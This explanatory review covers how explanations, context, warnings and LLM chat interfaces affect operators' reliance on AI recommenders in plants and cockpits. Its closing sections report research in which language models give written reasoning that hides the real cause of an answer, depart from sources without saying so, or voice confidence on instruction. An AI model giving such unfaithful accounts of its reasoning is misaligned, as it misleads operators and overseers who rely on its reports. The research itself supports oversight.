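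In both inspection experiments, 14 per cent of the images showed a defect or lesion. This is more than the participants would normally encounter, and people look harder for problems when they expect to find them. Senoner and colleagues argue that this had little influence on the comparison because everyone saw the same images. That supports the finding that heatmaps helped under those conditions, but the benefit could be larger or smaller on a production line where defects are rare.

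Simulators let researchers produce dangerous faults safely and determine the right response to them. But they cannot easily reproduce months of routine work, during which operators may stop reading explanations that have always supported good advice. All these experiments measured people over one or a few sessions, so they provide no evidence about whether this happens.

Simulator tests are better at predicting that an explanation will fail in the plant than that it will work. If alert operators in a test cannot use an explanation to catch wrong advice, tired operators who see such advice once a year are unlikely to manage it. If the alert operators do catch it, operators in the plant may still miss it because their task is harder.

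Even that version needs a lot of data. Suppose operators reject half of all wrong recommendations, and a plant wants to know whether a new explanation raises this to 65 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, the plant needs about 170 decisions on wrong recommendations with the explanation and another 170 without it. If each operator sees five wrong recommendations in a session, each group needs 34 operators, or more if some errors are much harder to spot than others. Few control rooms have that many operators, so several plants would have to run the trial together.

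## What helps operators notice when a recommendation is wrong?

To notice that a recommendation is wrong, an operator needs something to compare it with. That might be the state of the reactor, a known weakness of the recommender, or a conclusion the operator reached before seeing the advice. An explanation of the recommender's reasons may provide none of these. Researchers have therefore tried giving people information about the situation, telling them where the recommender fails, making them think before they accept advice, and helping them reason without recommending anything.

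### Contextual information

Contextual information describes the situation the operator has to decide about, rather than the recommender's reasons. At the reactor, it could include a plot of coolant flow over the past hour or a note that fitters are working on a valve. Engineers can display it without analyzing the model, which is useful when a vendor keeps the model secret or when methods such as SHAP and LIME are too slow or unstable.

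*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested the idea with a simulated Mars landing. Participants decided whether to land a probe along a proposed path or abort. Six charts showed features of the path, such as heating and acceleration, with shading for safe, risky and dangerous values. Participants made an initial decision, saw an "AI Mission Computer" recommendation, and then made a final decision.

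Some participants went straight to the charts. Others first saw three screens of context, showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. Both groups judged whether conditions were safe enough for a landing, and then learned the computer's judgement. Everyone was new to the task and completed ten landings after some practice.

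The experiment had two phases, each with 90 people. In the first, the computer's recommendations were always right. Before seeing a recommendation, people without context chose the same answer as the computer about 60 to 85 per cent of the time, and people with context about 80 to 95 per cent, so context helped people find the right answer themselves. After seeing the recommendation, all groups agreed with it about 90 per cent of the time.

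In the second phase, the recommendations were right only 60 per cent of the time and failed in particular weather conditions, which the researchers did not disclose. Context significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006), but the rate only fell towards 40 per cent. Overall agreement with the computer did not change significantly, but decisions may still have improved, because someone who accepts more right advice and less wrong advice may agree just as often as before.

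In the study by Srivastava and colleagues, trust did not differ significantly between people with and without context (p = 0.48 in the second phase). The results therefore do not support the claim in their abstract that context also calibrated trust accurately. People with context reported more effort and mental demand.

### Context compared with explanations

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) used the same task to compare context with explanations. The analysis covers 180 people, who all received advice that was right 60 per cent of the time. They worked with the charts alone, or with added context, a one-sentence explanation, or both. The explanation appeared with the recommendation and named two or three charts, saying, for example, that the heating looked risky and the acceleration particularly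 bad.

| Outcome | Result | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | About 70 per cent with no aid and 80 per cent with any aid | Every aid was better than none, with no significant difference between aids |
| Changing an initial decision to match the computer | Somewhat more common with an explanation alone than with context | A significant difference among the four groups, but no reported test of this comparison |
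| Final agreement with the computer | Closer to the ideal 60 per cent with any aid | Not significant (p = 0.11) |
| Trust, on the i-THAu scale | Slightly higher with no aid | Not significant |

On average, an aid therefore led to about one more correct decision in ten. The explanation helped as much as context did, but it also drew people more towards the advice. An operator influenced in this way may do well when the recommender is accurate and badly when it is not.

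The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. The paper gives a p-value below 0.0001 for changed decisions, but its F statistic of 3.469, with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The data for the group with no aid and the group with context alone came from the earlier experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned among all four groups at the same time, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

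Besides context, the context groups saw the computer's judgement of the landing conditions, which was always correct, even when its later recommendation was wrong. If the computer had judged the conditions risky and then recommended landing, the contradiction would have been a warning. People without context never saw this judgement, so some of the benefit may have come from a second, more reliable piece of advice.

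The explanations were also unusually helpful. When the recommendation was wrong, the researchers wrote an explanation that cited contradictory or ambiguous charts, which gave attentive readers a reason to doubt it. A real recommender might give a confident, coherent explanation for a bad recommendation.

Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context helped people work out the recommender's error boundary, meaning the conditions in which it fails. But they do not describe asking people to name those conditions. Someone who sees a dust storm can reject a recommendation to land without knowing anything about how the computer fails. Rejecting bad recommendations this way is still valuable, but it works only when the context reveals the problem. It did in this task because the computer failed in certain weather and the context included the weather. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they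 designed the errors so that novices could detect them.

In a chemical plant, the contextual information shown to operators may not reveal the recommender's errors. For example, if impurities in the raw material cause the recommender to fail, a plot of coolant flow will not show the problem. Engineers therefore have to choose which context to display based on the failures that are likely. The amount of detail may matter less, since an earlier experiment in the Mars series found similar benefits whether the display was abstract or very detailed.

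### Telling operators where the recommender fails

A more direct approach is to tell operators about a weakness before they start. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. Participants controlled a changing process with support from an AI system. One group learned about a specific weakness of the system, and another did not. The second experiment was more demanding and added a group that worked without AI support.

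People who knew about the AI's weakness performed better than those who did not, particularly when the AI made mistakes. Their trust was no lower once they had used the system. In the harder experiment, AI support also improved performance over manual work. These results suggest that vendors can admit a weakness without making operators abandon a useful system. They also fit Lee and See's earlier conclusion that people will use faulty automation if they know about the fault.

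Rieger and colleagues suggest that information about a system's weaknesses helps people manage errors and allocate their resources. Suppose the reactor's recommender gives 200 recommendations in a month, and 10 are wrong. Eight of the errors are among the 20 recommendations it makes in the hour after someone cleans a thermometer. An operator who knows this, and has time to check only 20 recommendations thoroughly, could catch those eight errors by checking those 20.

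| Recommendations the operator checks | Number checked | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 20 | 1 on average |
| Those made in the hour after cleaning | 20 | 8 |

The same amount of checking covers eight times as many errors. But the operator has to know that someone has cleaned the thermometer, so the maintenance log needs to be on the screen or within reach. Knowing the weakness helps most here when the operator also has information about the situation.

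The remaining two errors are among 180 recommendations that the operator now has a reason to accept. If the warning makes the operator less careful at other times, these errors become harder to catch. Engineers can also only teach operators about the weaknesses they know of, and a model update can remove an old weakness or add a new one.

A useful warning is specific about when the operator should be careful, unlike "The system may make mistakes in unusual conditions". "For an hour after cleaning, the thermometer reads high and the system may recommend unnecessary cuts" gives the operator a condition to recognise, the direction of the error and a reading to check. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such guidance should be most useful when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases, because people then have to learn when to rely on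 the AI and when to rely on themselves.

### Making people think first

Operators may have all this information and still not use it before accepting a recommendation. Cognitive forcing interfaces are designed to make people think about a decision before they can accept the AI's advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions. One made people decide for themselves before seeing the recommendation, one made them wait for it to appear, and one showed it only if they asked.

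According to Miller's summary of the results in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven Decision Support* (2023), cognitive forcing slightly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations but did not significantly improve overall performance. Participants also liked it least, which Buçinca and colleagues attributed to reluctance to make a mental effort. The lack of a significant improvement could mean that the effect was too small to detect, or that people rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice.

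Deciding first has drawbacks too. People may cling to their own answer, and those in the rearrest experiment were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. Time pressure raises the cost. Suppose a recommender is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and that forcing operators to decide first helps them reject an extra 10 per cent of the wrong recommendations. The number of errors it prevents, as a share of all decisions, is

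0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or one in every 200 decisions. If the extra step makes operators miss the reactor's two-minute deadline more often than that, and a missed deadline costs as much as accepting wrong advice, the plant is worse off. This calculation assumes that operators reject no extra right advice. If they do, cognitive forcing is even harder to justify.

A plant could limit this drawback by requiring an initial decision only when there is time for one. An operator adjusting tomorrow's production rate has time to think first. For emergencies, operators could practise the same step in a simulator instead, although the habit may not last in the control room.

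Software can also withhold advice selectively. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people saw recommendations only when the AI was more likely to be right about the case, and only the explanation otherwise. People thought more independently and over-relied on the AI less. This method requires a good estimate of when the AI is likely to be right, and that estimate may fail in the same unusual conditions as the recommender.

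### Evidence for and against each possibility

Miller objects to cognitive forcing mainly because it still centres on one recommendation. People think for a moment, and then the system gives reasons for its own answer. He proposes hypothesis-driven decision support, which does not necessarily recommend anything. It can help people narrow down the possibilities, and it provides evidence for and against whichever one they want to consider.

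Miller's reason is that a recommendation makes the operator work out both what is happening in the reactor and whether the recommender's reasoning is sound. Hypothesis-driven support focuses on what is happening in the reactor. For a rising temperature, it might offer the following:

| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The cooling is failing | Coolant flow has fallen by a third | The coolant valve is fully open |
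| The thermometer reads high | Fitters cleaned it an hour ago | A second thermometer is also rising |
| The new raw material reacts faster | The plant changed supplier yesterday | The temperature was steady until this morning |

An operator who suspected the thermometer would see that a second one gives a matching reading. An ordinary explanation might show the same operator only the reasons for cutting the feed.

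Miller draws on research showing that experts often use intuition to find a few likely answers and then look for evidence about each. In one study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on an initial answer did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Decision support should therefore let operators form a first idea and then help them test it.

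He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. He doubts that it will reduce mental effort, and acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. It would suit the Swedish pulp-mill operators, who search through hours of records when a value drifts, but probably not a reactor operator with two minutes, unless the system has already narrowed the possibilities to two or three.

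### Tests of hypothesis-driven support

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested Miller's idea with 302 laypeople, who classified houses as low, medium or high in price. One group saw a recommendation with the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw evidence for and against all three price ranges. The model was wrong about six of the twelve houses.

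| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence without the recommendation | Evidence for and against every range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the model when it was wrong | 73.9 per cent | 54.2 per cent | 53.3 per cent |
| Different answer from the model when it was right | 17.8 per cent | 41.3 per cent | 24.4 per cent |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

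The group with evidence about every range had significantly better Brier scores, which measure how far people's stated probabilities were from what turned out to be true. The times did not differ significantly. This group also repeated far fewer of the model's errors than people who saw recommendations, but disagreed with the model more often when it was right.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with recommendations, evidence about every range reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and agreement with right predictions by 6.6 points. If e is the share of predictions that are wrong, people avoid more of the model's errors than they lose of its right answers when

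20.6e > 6.6(1 − e)

which holds when e is above about 24 per cent. The model in the experiment was wrong half the time. For a recommender that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the exchange would be worthwhile only if repeating an error cost more than about six times as much as missing a right answer. Many errors at a chemical plant could meet that condition, but an operator who avoids the model's error can still make a different one.

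Evidence can also mislead. For one house, the evidence favoured the wrong price range, and all the participants followed it. Removing the recommendation does not help an operator if the evidence points to the same wrong answer.

Kornowicz got a less favourable result. Participants were given 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. Good estimates could earn them a bonus of up to £6. In the group that tested Miller's idea, participants had to press a button to see the evidence for and against. The evidence did not significantly improve their decisions, and they made little use of it.

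The two experiments differed in task, number of decisions and design of the evidence, so it is unclear why their results disagreed. The button is one plausible reason, because the people pricing houses saw some evidence by default. Operators may likewise leave an optional panel closed, especially if they already feel confident.

### Changes that accuracy does not reveal

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied how much evidence people needed before giving an answer. They asked 290 laypeople whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of which were misleading. Some participants received an AI's recommendation, with or without additional information, while others explored evidence without a recommendation or worked alone. The AI's advice was right 70 per cent of the time.

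The analysis used signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish two situations from how readily they choose one answer. It starts with the hit rate H, the share of real themes people identify, and the false alarm rate F, the share of absent themes they report as present. Z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve.

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

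A higher d′ means people distinguish the situations better. A lower c means they need less evidence to say something is present.

Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But compared with working alone, plain recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. Decisions took an average of 48.5 seconds with evidence alone, compared with 28.9 seconds with plain recommendations.

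Such a shift could go unnoticed at a reactor, for example. Suppose an operator detects 80 per cent of developing runaways and raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of normal situations. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 without changing sensitivity gives these results.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Runaways detected | 80 per cent | 88 per cent |
| False alarms in normal situations | 20 per cent | 31 per cent |
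| Accuracy if both situations are equally common | 80 per cent | 79 per cent |

Accuracy hardly changes, but the operator makes different mistakes. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. It is not always harmful, because a plant where a missed runaway costs 50 times as much as an unnecessary cut would want operators to act on less evidence. The concern is that the display determines how much evidence they require, when the plant's assessment of the risks should.

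Evidence without a recommendation may still shift the criterion, since the experiment's measured shift of 0.09 could be real even though it was not statistically significant. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. They base this on differences in task knowledge among laypeople doing word puzzles, so it is weak evidence about veteran operators.

### Supporting pilots before an emergency

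In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied 32 professional airline pilots, who knew their work well. In a flight simulator, the pilots had to choose another airport when they could not reach their destination. The researchers wanted to encourage forward reasoning, in which people start from the situation and work towards a decision, rather than backward reasoning, in which they start from a recommendation and check whether it seems acceptable.

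The researchers compared four versions of a display, each with eight pilots:

- The basic version listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and distances once an emergency occurred.
- The recommendation version also suggested up to three airports.
- Continuous support displayed the airports during normal flight too, and highlighted possible problems such as strong crosswinds. It made no recommendations.
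- The combined version provided continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In the most revealing scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The system recommended diverting to Hanover, which had good connections to Hamburg. But Hanover was filling up with other diverted aircraft, and the system had no information about traffic. Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

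| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Basic | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

The difference between the basic and recommendation versions was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.02), but the estimated increase in risk was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that included no effect. The result would also not be significant after correcting for testing three versions against the basic one. The difference between six pilots and three could easily be due to chance, so the study does not establish that continuous support reduces over-reliance on recommendations.

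The pilots' comments make the explanation more plausible. Three pilots ignored the recommendations and thought for themselves, and two of them were the only ones in their group to consider the traffic. But continuous support could also mislead pilots, because a highlight can act like a recommendation. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, and pilots found the colour hard to ignore even when they judged the runways safe.

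Before the scenarios, the researchers told all the pilots that the AI considered only what was in its table. Traffic was not in the table, yet most pilots in the recommendation group overlooked it. The warning was general, whereas the information in Rieger and colleagues' experiments described a particular weakness. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a specific warning such as "the system does not know how busy Hanover is" would probably have been harder to overlook.

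Pilots were also more interested in the system's limits than in its calculations. Seventeen asked exactly what its assessments covered, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach. Three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. Thirty of the 32 said the greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they normally have to collect from several places.

The simulator was realistic, but each pilot worked alone. An airliner normally has two pilots, who can question each other's choices. A second pilot might have considered the traffic, or might have accepted Hanover just as quickly.

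### When to show an explanation

Showing an explanation with a recommendation is convenient, but it leads people to consider the system's answer before they have their own. Showing information earlier lets them form a view first. Some of the pilots wanted recommendations only after they had made a decision. One compared this to a captain who lets the first officer speak before naming a preferred airport, because the first officer might otherwise simply agree.

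Context is most useful when operators get it before the recommendation. In the Mars experiments, for example, people judged the conditions before they assessed the landing path. Operators can learn about a system's weakness even earlier, during training, and get a reminder when the relevant condition occurs. If the situation allows, the reasons for a particular recommendation can wait until the operator has had a chance to form a view. If there is no time to read them, they may be more useful afterwards. The French air traffic controllers likewise considered their heatmap better suited to training and planning.

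Information that could reveal a dangerous error should be visible without a request, because operators who mistakenly think a recommendation is sound have no obvious reason to ask for it. Kornowicz's participants also made little use of evidence they had to ask for. Explanations on request save space and attention, and they suit operators who already have a specific question, such as whether the model takes maintenance into account.

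Another way to avoid clutter is to show an explanation only when the operator and the recommender disagree, which is when Fennedy and colleagues found explanations especially valuable to controllers. But the system then has to know what the operator thinks, which usually means asking for an initial decision, and it gives no explanation when both make the same mistake.

In the Mars experiment, explanations alone drew people towards the advice, so when an operator disagrees with a recommendation, a one-sided explanation might persuade them to abandon a correct decision. The operator would be better able to choose if they saw evidence for both answers, or a reading that could show which is right.

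### Workload and delay

Most of these methods require more work from operators. In the 2024 Mars experiment, people with any aid reported significantly more mental demand than people with none. Decisions also took longer, mostly when people had to rate all six charts individually. The size of the delay is hard to judge because Srivastava and Feigh report a baseline of roughly three seconds, which seems too short for studying six charts.

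In the word-puzzle experiment, exploring evidence without a recommendation added almost 20 seconds to each decision. The same delay at the reactor would use about a sixth of the operator's two minutes. That might be acceptable for a single decision, but not if several alarms required decisions at the same time.

Better support does not have to slow decisions if operators do some of the work before the emergency. When an engine failed in the flight simulator, pilots with continuous support decided 99 seconds faster on average than those with the basic display, and pilots with the combined version decided 119 seconds faster. Pilots with recommendations alone decided 85 seconds faster, but this difference was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. In an urgent medical emergency, pilots with the combined version were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference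 was not significant either. Many of them had already chosen an airport for such an emergency, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their plan.

Preparation helped less when events interrupted it. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine while the aircraft moved and their earlier picture of the situation became partly out of date. Most had prepared for an urgent landing and had to reconsider when Hamburg closed. A reactor operator could have the same difficulty if an unrelated alarm took up the minutes before a recommendation appeared.

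Continuous support also requires operators to pay attention when nothing is wrong. An operator would have to keep looking at coolant flow, maintenance work and possible causes of trouble through hundreds of ordinary shifts to be ready for one bad recommendation. The pilots' single session of about 90 minutes was too short to show whether people would keep this up.

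## Do conversational explanations from language models help operators?

Large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, let an operator ask for information in ordinary words. The reactor operator could type "Why cut the feed now?" and read a two-sentence reply instead of interpreting "pressure: 30 points". How useful the reply is depends on where its reasons come from.

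A language model can explain a recommendation made by a separate system, or it can produce both the recommendation and the reasons for it. In the first case, a method such as SHAP calculates an explanation and the language model puts it into words, so engineers can compare the model's reply with the calculation. In the second case, engineers have only the explanation the model gives. The chat window may look the same to the operator in both cases.

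### How a question becomes an answer

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat system that explains alerts from a classifier that uses network traffic and flight data to detect cyberattacks on drones. When someone asks about an alert, a language model (Llama 3.1) matches the question to one of four types, calls the tool that calculates the answer, and summarizes the result. The tools produce SHAP values, counterfactuals, what-if calculations, and curves showing how a measurement generally affects the classifier's output.

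The same steps could work for the plant alarm with two readings. If both readings are high, the operator might ask, "Would the alarm still sound if the temperature were normal?"

| Step | Correct result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The operator means the present alarm | The wording also fits an earlier alarm, and the system answers about that one |
| Choice of tool | A what-if calculation | The language model chooses SHAP and reports that temperature contributed 20 points, so the operator expects a score of 40 |
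| Calculated output | A score of 30 | The language model changes the pressure instead of the temperature and gets 20, or the explanation method is itself unfaithful |
| Written summary | "No. The score would be 30, and the alarm sounds at 50." | The summary leaves out the figures, adds a cause that nobody calculated, or contradicts the result |

Nguyen and colleagues used a deletion test to check whether the SHAP values were faithful to the classifier. The test does not cover the sentences that the language model writes about those values.

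An error in the summary is hard to notice because everything before it may be correct. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how language models depart from source documents when their task is to stay faithful to them. With sources that the paper calls opposing, 65 per cent of Claude Sonnet's reasoning dismissed the source as misinformation before an unfaithful output. GPT-4o's main failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three. These failures may be much rarer in a control room, because a model has less reason to reject a list of sensor readings than a disputed document. But an operator who sees only the summary could not detect a change that the model did not mention.

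### Chat and dashboard explanations of drone alerts

Nguyen and colleagues divided 57 participants evenly among three conditions: no explanation, a dashboard, and a chat that used the same calculated explanations as the dashboard.

The researchers do not describe how they assigned people to groups, so the groups may have differed from the start. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, once before and once after using their assigned interface. The classifier was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. The researchers chose the alerts so that its stated confidence would not show which ones it had classified correctly.

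| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the classifier | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR (initial errors corrected after right advice) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR (right initial decisions kept despite wrong advice) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Decision accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70 per cent of the time. The chat group's 71 per cent is practically the same, and with about 19 people in each group, the dashboard group's 74 per cent is not clearly better either. Both groups did better than people without explanations, who rejected too many correct verdicts.

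Taken at face value, the RSR for chat means that people abandoned 89 per cent of their correct decisions when the classifier wrongly disagreed. When it was right to disagree, they accepted its correction only 48 per cent of the time. However, each person saw only six wrong verdicts, so the RSR averages are based on very few decisions per person.

The evidence that chat is worse than a dashboard is also weaker than it looks in the table. The published tests compare all three groups at once, and none compares chat with the dashboard directly. If each person counts as one observation, the difference of 0.18 in RSR has a standard error of about 0.12, so it could be due to chance. The published test statistic for RSR is 38.26, but these averages and spreads would normally produce about 10 with 57 people. The analysis may have treated several results from each person as independent.

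*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025), an earlier comparison, points in the same direction. A conversational interface gave people a better understanding of an AI system and more trust in it than a dashboard did. People over-relied on the AI with both interfaces, and conversations powered by language-model agents made this worse. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

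In the drone experiment, participants rated the chat and dashboard interfaces almost equally. Chat scored 4.10 for the usefulness and clarity of its explanations and the dashboard 3.90. For trust, chat scored 4.23 and the dashboard 4.20. A company that relied on these ratings might choose chat without learning how often its staff accept wrong verdicts.

Nguyen and colleagues required participants to have experience with AI or machine-learning concepts, so their results are weak evidence about operators who are not experts in machine learning. Such operators might find a dashboard of SHAP values harder to use and gain more from chat, or they might be less able to recognise a poor answer. Participants also reviewed past alerts, which is less urgent than deciding within two minutes what to do about a reactor.

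### Chat as a way to find plant data

A language model can also help people find data without recommending anything. Figliè and colleagues tested this use with 134 industrial managers by comparing a chat to a dashboard. The chat used GPT-4o to retrieve machine signals, alarms and maintenance records, and the dashboard displayed the same data without AI.

| Task | Time with chat | Time with dashboard | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard |
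|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 81 seconds | 118 seconds | 93 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Middle | 209 seconds | 181 seconds | 87 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Hardest | 380 seconds | 339 seconds | 47 per cent | 50 per cent |

Chat was reliably faster than the dashboard only for the easiest task, finding the day with the lowest energy consumption, and there was no reliable overall difference in accuracy. Figliè and colleagues suggest that chat becomes less helpful on harder tasks because people have to remember and compare earlier replies, whereas a dashboard shows several readings at once.

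Part of the time saved may also come from having a written task to copy into the chat, which operators in a real plant rarely have. Of the 64 chat users, the 29 who copied some of the task finished about 59 seconds faster on average than the rest, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Only the chat used AI, so the experiment compared two complete ways of finding information rather than two explanations of the same advice. It also measured only intended reliance. People did not prefer the chat as the sole basis for a decision, but they were more willing to rely on it than on the dashboard if they could first check the result with another analytical tool. The researchers wrote these questions for the study and had not validated them, so the answers are only weak evidence that people want a second source when they use chat.

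### Length, sources and expressions of doubt

When a language model explains its answer, people may judge the answer by how complete the explanation looks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

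The researchers measured how well people could tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.50. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal confidence contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

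A language model's wording can convey some of its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were less confident in an answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". They then selected the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people estimated the answers' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer. A reactor operator who learns that a recommendation is doubtful, by contrast, may have other instruments to consult.

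A model's expressions of doubt or certainty help operators only if they are based on a confidence measure that engineers have checked against outcomes. In one experiment, researchers could make a model express doubt or certainty about any answer by instructing it to. An operator should therefore not assume that a hedge in a chat reply reflects a calculation of confidence.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column averages participants' accuracy when the model's answer was right and when it was wrong.

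| Added to the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 per cent | 78.2 per cent | 44.5 per cent |
| Explanation | 78.2 per cent | 82.8 per cent | 47.7 per cent |
| Sources | 73.4 per cent | 68.2 per cent | 52.6 per cent |
| Both | 79.9 per cent | 76.9 per cent | 51.5 per cent |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Sources did best overall because half the answers were wrong. At the same rates of agreement, explanations alone would produce more correct decisions than sources alone if the model were wrong less than about 25 per cent of the time. Sources might still be preferable in a plant, because accepting a wrong answer can do far more harm than rejecting a right one.

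An inconsistent explanation can alert readers to a wrong answer. Three of the wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures showing that about half do. People agreed with these three answers 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. More coherent writing from a language model may therefore make wrong answers harder to notice without making the model more accurate. None of these experiments varied fluency on its own, so they do not show how much it adds to the effects of length and content.

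Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. But when Warren and colleagues put two evidence documents inside the fact-checking screen, 64 per cent of people opened both for every claim, and only three of 208 opened none. These participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong, with no significant difference between the types of explanation. They all had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence contributed to the gap between 73 and 36 per cent. Together, the two experiments suggest people are much more likely to check material on the same screen than material behind a link.

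Some people also relied on the written explanation instead of checking all the evidence. Among people who had no explanation, 83 per cent opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had one. An operator may likewise read the chat's summary of a coolant trace without looking at the trace.

 

### Why stated reasons can differ from real causes

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. The model generates these steps as text, and they may not describe the calculation behind the answer, even though they look like a record of it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should not treat such text as an explanation without further checks.

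Chen and colleagues added a suggested answer to a question and looked for cases where it influenced the model. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. The rest of the time, the written reasoning gave other grounds for the answer.

Something similar could happen at the reactor. Suppose a supervisor has written "probably the coolant again" in the shift log, and a language model that reads the log recommends a cut, citing the temperature trend. If the note determined the recommendation, the operator would mistake a colleague's guess for an independent analysis. The recommendation could be wrong even if the temperature trend is real.

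Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with its internal calculation. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised patterns for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the usual school method of adding digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the method it described was valid, but the explanation left out part of what the model had done.

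The hint experiments do not show that written reasoning is always irrelevant. Barez and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that such tests can overstate the problem, and they do not require an explanation to include every internal step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to perform well, but also evidence that models can keep generating reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links how much the reasoning affects the answer to the difficulty of the task. A routine recommendation could therefore come with reasoning that had little effect on it, although nobody has established this for plant operation.

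The acknowledgement rates above are for models from 2025, so they do not show how often the leading models of late 2026 would omit a hint. More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations as well as in more artificial tests. They found examples of unfaithful reasoning in reasoning models without planting any hints.

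The researchers change one part of the input and see whether the behaviour changes. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", leaving the calculation unchanged, the model made the error only once in 30 attempts. A sensor's name might similarly influence a model that reads plant data, and an operator would have little reason to suspect it.

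Engineers could test a recommender's stated reasons by changing the inputs those reasons cite. If it recommends a cut "because coolant flow has fallen", they can restore the flow reading to normal in a copy of the data and run the recommender on that copy repeatedly. If it still recommends the cut every time, the stated reason was probably not decisive. Examining the model's internal activity may not be a quicker alternative. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools for interpreting that activity, and none improved predictions of how a model's behaviour would change.

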